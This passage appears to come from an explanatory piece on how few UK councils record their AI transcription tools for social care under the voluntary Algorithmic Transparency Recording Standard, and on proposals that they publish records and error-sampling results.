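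The standard is voluntary for councils, and few use it. In June 2026 the government's register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed nine councils: Barnet, Bristol, Camden, Dorset, Ealing, Leeds, Sutton, Warwickshire and West Berkshire. The list omits Newcastle, which has also produced a record, so the real number may be slightly higher. By comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute counted 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care.

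Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about AI in London's 32 boroughs. Adult social care was the most common area of use, but only four boroughs had an ATRS record. Eleven had published a strategy or similar document, and local media had covered AI in 16. The researchers called the result patchy and found it troubling because London has more experience with these tools and more outside scrutiny than most places.

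Newcastle City Council's record, *Magic Notes*, names the tool, confirms that an outside company is involved, gives an email address and identifies an assistant director as the senior person responsible. If Joan lived in Newcastle, her daughter could use it to find out whom to ask about the software without making a freedom of information request.

The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* states an intention to extend the requirement beyond central government over time, but gives councils no deadline. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to make councils record their AI transcription tools. This would take some staff time, and the standard exempts information that could cause harm, including harm to someone's commercial interests. If councils also had to publish the results of their sampling,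 advocates and regulators could compare error rates between councils that use the same tool and ask why one council's social workers catch far more errors than another's.
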